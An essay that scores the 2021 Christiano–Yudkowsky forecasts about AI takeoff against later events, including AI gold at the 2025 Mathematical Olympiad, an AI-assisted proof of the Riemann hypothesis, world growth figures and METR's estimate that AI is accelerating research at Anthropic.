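In November 2021, in the comments under one of the published chats, Christiano said that an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by a series of shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and a gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of a gold in 2024 at about 1%, then raised it to perhaps 2%, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. Another commenter cited a Metaculus forecast of about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled that to "at least 16%" and said he would have to look into it before saying how much more.

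Christiano then went through the papers from 2011 to 2020 and found that he had underestimated how often four solutions are enough for gold. Two of the ten papers now looked possible for a very impressive theorem prover, and four more looked tough but possible. He raised his forecast to 8% for a gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

He kept 4% as his probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests. This was closer to what he believed, because an AI could win gold in a lucky year without doing anything that looked very hard to him. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

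He published the terms in February 2022 and, after emailing Yudkowsky, treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%. Nobody staked money. The loser would give up "epistemic credit", measured in bits:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

The difference is fair because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would have been weak evidence. Christiano would have had to win nearly eight such bets to earn one bit. Under their own forecasts, Christiano expected to gain about 0.04 bits (0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1) and Yudkowsky about 0.05.

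Christiano at first suggested that someone who trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight after a gold. A commenter objected that a factor of two was far too strong, given that neither had put much effort into the question, and proposed about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of thinking by each man, which is imperfect evidence about whose model of AI is right.

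### The result

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems, a silver-medal score. Christiano had said in advance that a silver would not count in Yudkowsky's favor.

Before the 2025 contest, he set out rules in a comment on Manifold, a prediction-market site where people were trading on whether an AI would win gold by the end of that year. The AI had to exist before 15 July, keep to the human time limits and submit a single proof for each problem, with no partial credit. The proofs could be in ordinary or formal language. He also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

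That July, OpenAI and Google each announced an experimental language model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the contest's coordinators graded Google's. A commenter under Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result and that the market had resolved to yes, so Yudkowsky won the bit at stake.

Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held. In 2024 problem 6 was a functional equation, which is algebra, and problem 3 was combinatorics, so his rule selects problem 3. DeepMind's systems solved problem 6 but not problem 3, and a trader on Manifold pointed out that they had also taken days. In 2025 problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selects problem 6, the only problem that neither language model solved. The forecast earned Christiano no credit because Yudkowsky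 had never given a competing probability. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only about 0.06 bits.

### How much should a gold medal change anyone's mind?

Christiano had said beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He thought it would suggest that takeoff is limited by social facts and engineering effort, rather than proceeding slowly through smooth scaling. Together with his 8% forecast, his hard-takeoff probabilities imply that he gave gold about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be hard and 6% if it wasn't.

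But he had also promised a somewhat smaller update if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. This happened, so by his own terms he should have ended up below 50%.

Even that may be too much, because Christiano gave good reasons to think the bet was weak evidence. It mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, where there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result didn't reveal much about the nature of intelligence. Investment in theorem proving had been low, so a surprise there doesn't contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. The work also had too little economic value to test his forecast of huge investment. A result that bears so little on the arguments for a gradual takeoff doesn't seem to justify moving 20 points towards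 a hard one.

Christiano also pointed out a selection effect in 2025. Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with from everything Christiano had said, which is where one would expect to find Christiano's mistakes. Still, Christiano had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover would get lucky in a year when four solutions were enough for gold. Instead, two language models won gold in a year that required five.

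Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this was less of an achievement than it sounds. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated the difficulty of the six problems at 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. The contest usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had a single, exceptionally hard one. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. DeepMind's AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and a Google language model had solved one rated 30 from the American national contest by May 2025. The five solved problems therefore required only abilities that AI had already shown. The improvement was in reliability, since the models had one submission for each problem and left no logical gaps.

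On a more typical exam, the same models might well have missed gold, and Christiano would have won his 0.13 bits. Epoch AI also describes the improvement as incremental, which is closer to the progress Christiano expects than to a sudden jump. Yudkowsky was right that gold could come much sooner than Christiano thought, but the bet was about the date, and early gold is compatible with either kind of takeoff.

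## Which world do events since 2021 resemble?

In November 2026, sixteen months after the Olympiad gold medals, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that such a proof would be a sign of Eliezer-world if it came before AI greatly sped up economic growth, and it did. In October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). That is less than half the 7% Christiano had used as a threshold. But the way the proof came about looks a good deal like Paul-world.

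### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted it. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked both versions and found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann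 Hypothesis* (2026).

Based on the probabilities the two men gave in 2021, the proof provides between a quarter of a bit and one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The lower figure seems more accurate, because it comes from his forecast for a world in which AGI was only about five years away.

Christiano can point out that the proof came from a general language model at a heavily funded company. A small team with a secret method would have looked much more like Eliezer-world. The field was also crowded. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Alpöge and Claude started from that published result and finished the full proof about six weeks later, on 16 November.

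There were also weaker predecessors, and Williams lists the main ones from the previous six months. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems that carry a million-dollar prize. In October it released more than 700 results at once. Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that one of them concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

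The hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie exactly on one line. The weaker version says only that they lie within some fixed distance of it, smaller than 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that the distance was at most 1/2, but nobody had proved a smaller fixed bound. At a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He answered that one couldn't be sure any more, because AI had already brought the distance down to 3/8 (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

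Few people drew the same conclusion. The Metaculus forecast was 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Mowshowitz thinks people really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, because many forecasters don't update their numbers, but nowhere near 2026. A panel of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that humans or AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050.

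Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that "in hindsight somebody will always be able to draw a straight-line graph", which fairly describes what happened. Anyone can now arrange the results from May to November in order of difficulty, but hardly anyone extended the series in October. Still, Christiano claimed that weaker systems would come first and do a weaker version of the same thing, and they did. The gap between them was only six weeks to six months, whereas people would have had years in Paul-world as Christiano described it in 2021.

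### The economy

The IMF expects the world economy to grow 3.4% in 2027, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026). Output would have to grow 19% a year to double in four years, so the economic transformation that Christiano predicted has not begun, at least in total output.

The ordinary growth since 2021 is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view than it seems, because both men expected it to stay ordinary for a while. Christiano told him in 2021 that if they turned out to agree about the near future, Yudkowsky shouldn't come back in five years and point out how much the world looked like his description.

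Investment separates the two pictures better. Xinhua reports that the IMF raised its global forecast by 0.1 percentage points because economies lifted by the AI investment boom offset those hurt by conflict in the Middle East. AI spending large enough to affect that forecast must far exceed the price of one chip factory, roughly the level at which Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised. He meant investment in AGI specifically, and much of this money pays for data centres that run existing products. Even so, AI has become a large industry before becoming overwhelmingly powerful, as Christiano expected.

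The revenue of the leading AI companies has also grown quickly. Excluding Google's Gemini, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate (Todd 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth speeds up even if neither company's own growth rate changes.

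These rates are higher than Christiano guessed for AI products in 2021. For example, he expected the value of machine translation to grow "more like 2x/year than 10x/year". But he said the really crazy event would be somebody spending $1 billion and then earning $100 billion a year from it, whereas these companies have grown fast over several years while spending enormous sums.

World output is a poor early indicator of such growth. Suppose an industry makes up 0.1% of the world economy and grows eightfold in a year. That adds 0.7 percentage points to world growth, which a war or a bad harvest could hide. Growing eightfold again the next year would add about 5.6 points. In practice the second year would be harder, because some AI revenue replaces other spending and companies can't build chip factories that fast. But the example shows that smooth growth in AI can be hard to see in world output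 until a year or two before it accounts for most of world growth.

Christiano wrote in 2021 that if takeoff turned out to be fast, he still expected it to happen through the same gradual feedback, but with AI companies at only about 1% of the economy when it began. In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra described one way this could happen. She worried that companies would use AI mainly to speed up research on AI and hardware. They would earn enough to keep going but wouldn't bother to build a great personal assistant, since that would become much easier after the explosion. On either account, evidence of a fast takeoff would be found inside the AI companies.

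### The speed of AI research

In the autumn of 2026, staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

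Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many tests. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

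METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

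Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The published index is therefore the weaker part of the case. It also covers tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved most.

#### What a doubled pace implies

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must be helping researchers if the estimate is right. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her model treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while compute still contributes one, the algorithms must contribute three, which is triple their earlier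 rate.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each, so tripling progress without more computing power requires nine times as much research labour. Cotra also allows for good ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones, and estimates about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

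The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The same steps, without the last allowance, give:

| Overall pace compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the overall pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one, so this method can't show whether AI is just a useful assistant or has transformed the laboratory. The tenfold figure is a reasonable central guess, though Cotra calls it very uncertain.

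#### Gradual feedback or the start of a jump?

The acceleration so far looks more like the feedback Christiano described. In 2021 he guessed that progress would be "maybe 2x faster" by the time AI did most of the work of improving AI, and that it would keep speeding up from there. METR's estimate is close to this, although people still lead the research. In the earlier multiplication model of self-improvement, a doubled pace corresponds to k = 0.5, well short of the point where AI could sustain progress alone.

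Events may be moving faster than Christiano forecast, and in a different order. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If he is right, the pace has doubled before AI does most of the research.

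A gradual feedback loop can also finish very quickly. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That would leave little time for the economic half of Paul-world. If the IMF's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, world output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2028 and 2029 to double over the four years ending in 2029. So if AI causes a one-year doubling before the end of the decade, it will probably count as a hard takeoff by Christiano's own test, even if capabilities rose smoothly throughout.

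In this case, Christiano would have been right about how AI comes to improve itself but wrong about how much of the world would change first. Yudkowsky would have been right that the economy stays ordinary until late, but he mainly blamed regulation and slow adoption, and the reason here would be that there was too little time for it to change.

### New ideas or more of the same?

Yudkowsky expected AGI to need one to four more big insights. Christiano thought in 2021 that models would keep getting better at reasoning and automated research through scaling, known training methods and simple ways of using more computing power while answering, all of which he described as "nothing clever".

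Today's leading models are recognisably descended from GPT-3. The largest addition is training them to reason at length before they answer, with rewards for answers that pass a test. Rewarding correct answers was a familiar idea in 2021, so Christiano can count this as one of his simple strategies, while Yudkowsky can count it as one of his missing insights because GPT-3 could not do it and the effect was large. They had the same trouble agreeing on how to count the ideas behind deep learning, and nothing since has given them a better method.

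The shape of the progress is more informative. A single big idea should raise performance once, after which progress returns to its old rate unless more such ideas follow. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should rise and stay high. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, with progress at the usual rate before and after. Greater model size might explain that jump without any new idea. But the models that Anthropic had kept internal continued along the steeper line, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

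This favours Christiano only modestly, because a steeper line made of many small improvements would look the same as one made of several large ones in quick succession, and Anthropic has not published what its improvements were. Christiano's more specific claim, that no small team could make a large leap in a crowded field, has also not been clearly tested here, since the companies with the best results are the ones with the most money.

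### The five-year forecasts

In November 2021 Christiano also made forecasts about what scaled-up models would do within five years. Those five years have now passed, and his forecasts were mostly too cautious.

He expected steady improvement at theorem proving, learning new skills and automating research, but not human level. "We'll have crappy versions of all of them," he wrote. He was clearly wrong about theorem proving, since mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. His median guess for Olympiad mathematics was that programs would solve 10% of the problems on the contest's shortlist, excluding geometry and one type of inequality. In 2025, AI solved five of the six contest problems, which are drawn from that shortlist. He had given his number almost no thought, but it shows that the field progressed much faster than he expected.

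Automated research is a closer call. AI can't yet run a laboratory without people, so a strict reading of "human level" may still favour him, but a tool that makes expert researchers several times faster is hard to call crappy.

Another of Christiano's forecasts has held up better. He thought it "pretty likely" that within five years, known methods could produce a system clearly on track to improve itself, able to propose changes and judge them well enough to move in the right direction. He imagined it would have the judgement of "a dumb kid" and take a long time to get anywhere. A few lines later he put the chance at perhaps 10% overall, and much higher if somebody made a serious effort, which companies did. He also believed that Yudkowsky would consider such a system unlikely without some missing ingredient, so this forecast is more useful than the Olympiad bet for telling the two views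 apart.

Yudkowsky offered fewer forecasts and hedged them more. He wrote that the final stretch could begin in 2022 and be over by 2024, but he meant this as an expression of ignorance, so the fact that it didn't happen is little evidence against his view. He also said that he would "very tentatively guess" that AGI would kill everyone before self-driving cars became commercial. That guess was wrong if robotaxis count, since companies such as Waymo now sell driverless rides in several American cities.

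A commenter suggested a stricter version, in which anyone could buy or hire a car that could drive itself from the East Coast to the West Coast. Robotaxis confined to particular cities don't meet that condition. We can't learn much from the guess without an agreed definition, but it suggests Yudkowsky expected either that self-driving cars would develop more slowly than they have so far or that the end would come sooner.

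Yudkowsky also guessed that a model the size of GPT-3 already contained enough understanding to translate Chinese like a native speaker, if somebody found the right way to train it. Christiano didn't find this surprising, so the guess can't help decide between their views, whether or not it is right.

### How others read the record

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared its proof to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Uranium at that level isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might soon make some that is. He argued that the methods behind the proof should work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

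This is a stronger reading than he gave in 2021, when he didn't insist that the proof would be a sign. His comparison is also about how close the danger is, rather than how it arrives. A stockpile of partly enriched uranium is the kind of visible intermediate stage Christiano predicted.

Williams considers whether the alarm is misplaced. The kind of intelligence that proves the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over to much beyond mathematics and coding, and the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof would then be weaker evidence of general intelligence. Takeoff would not necessarily be slower, though, because AI research is largely coding and mathematics, and Williams notes that the optimisation needed to improve AI resembles the work that went into the proof.

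METR's estimate changed more people's views of how soon self-improvement might run away than the proof did. Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and thought it pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz had not expected the estimate to surprise them, since people at the AI companies had been saying for some time that progress was accelerating.

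The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic could have worked this out from the released models. Christiano expected the years before takeoff to be full of upheaval everyone could see, but so far the clearest evidence of his feedback loop is in documents the public can't read.
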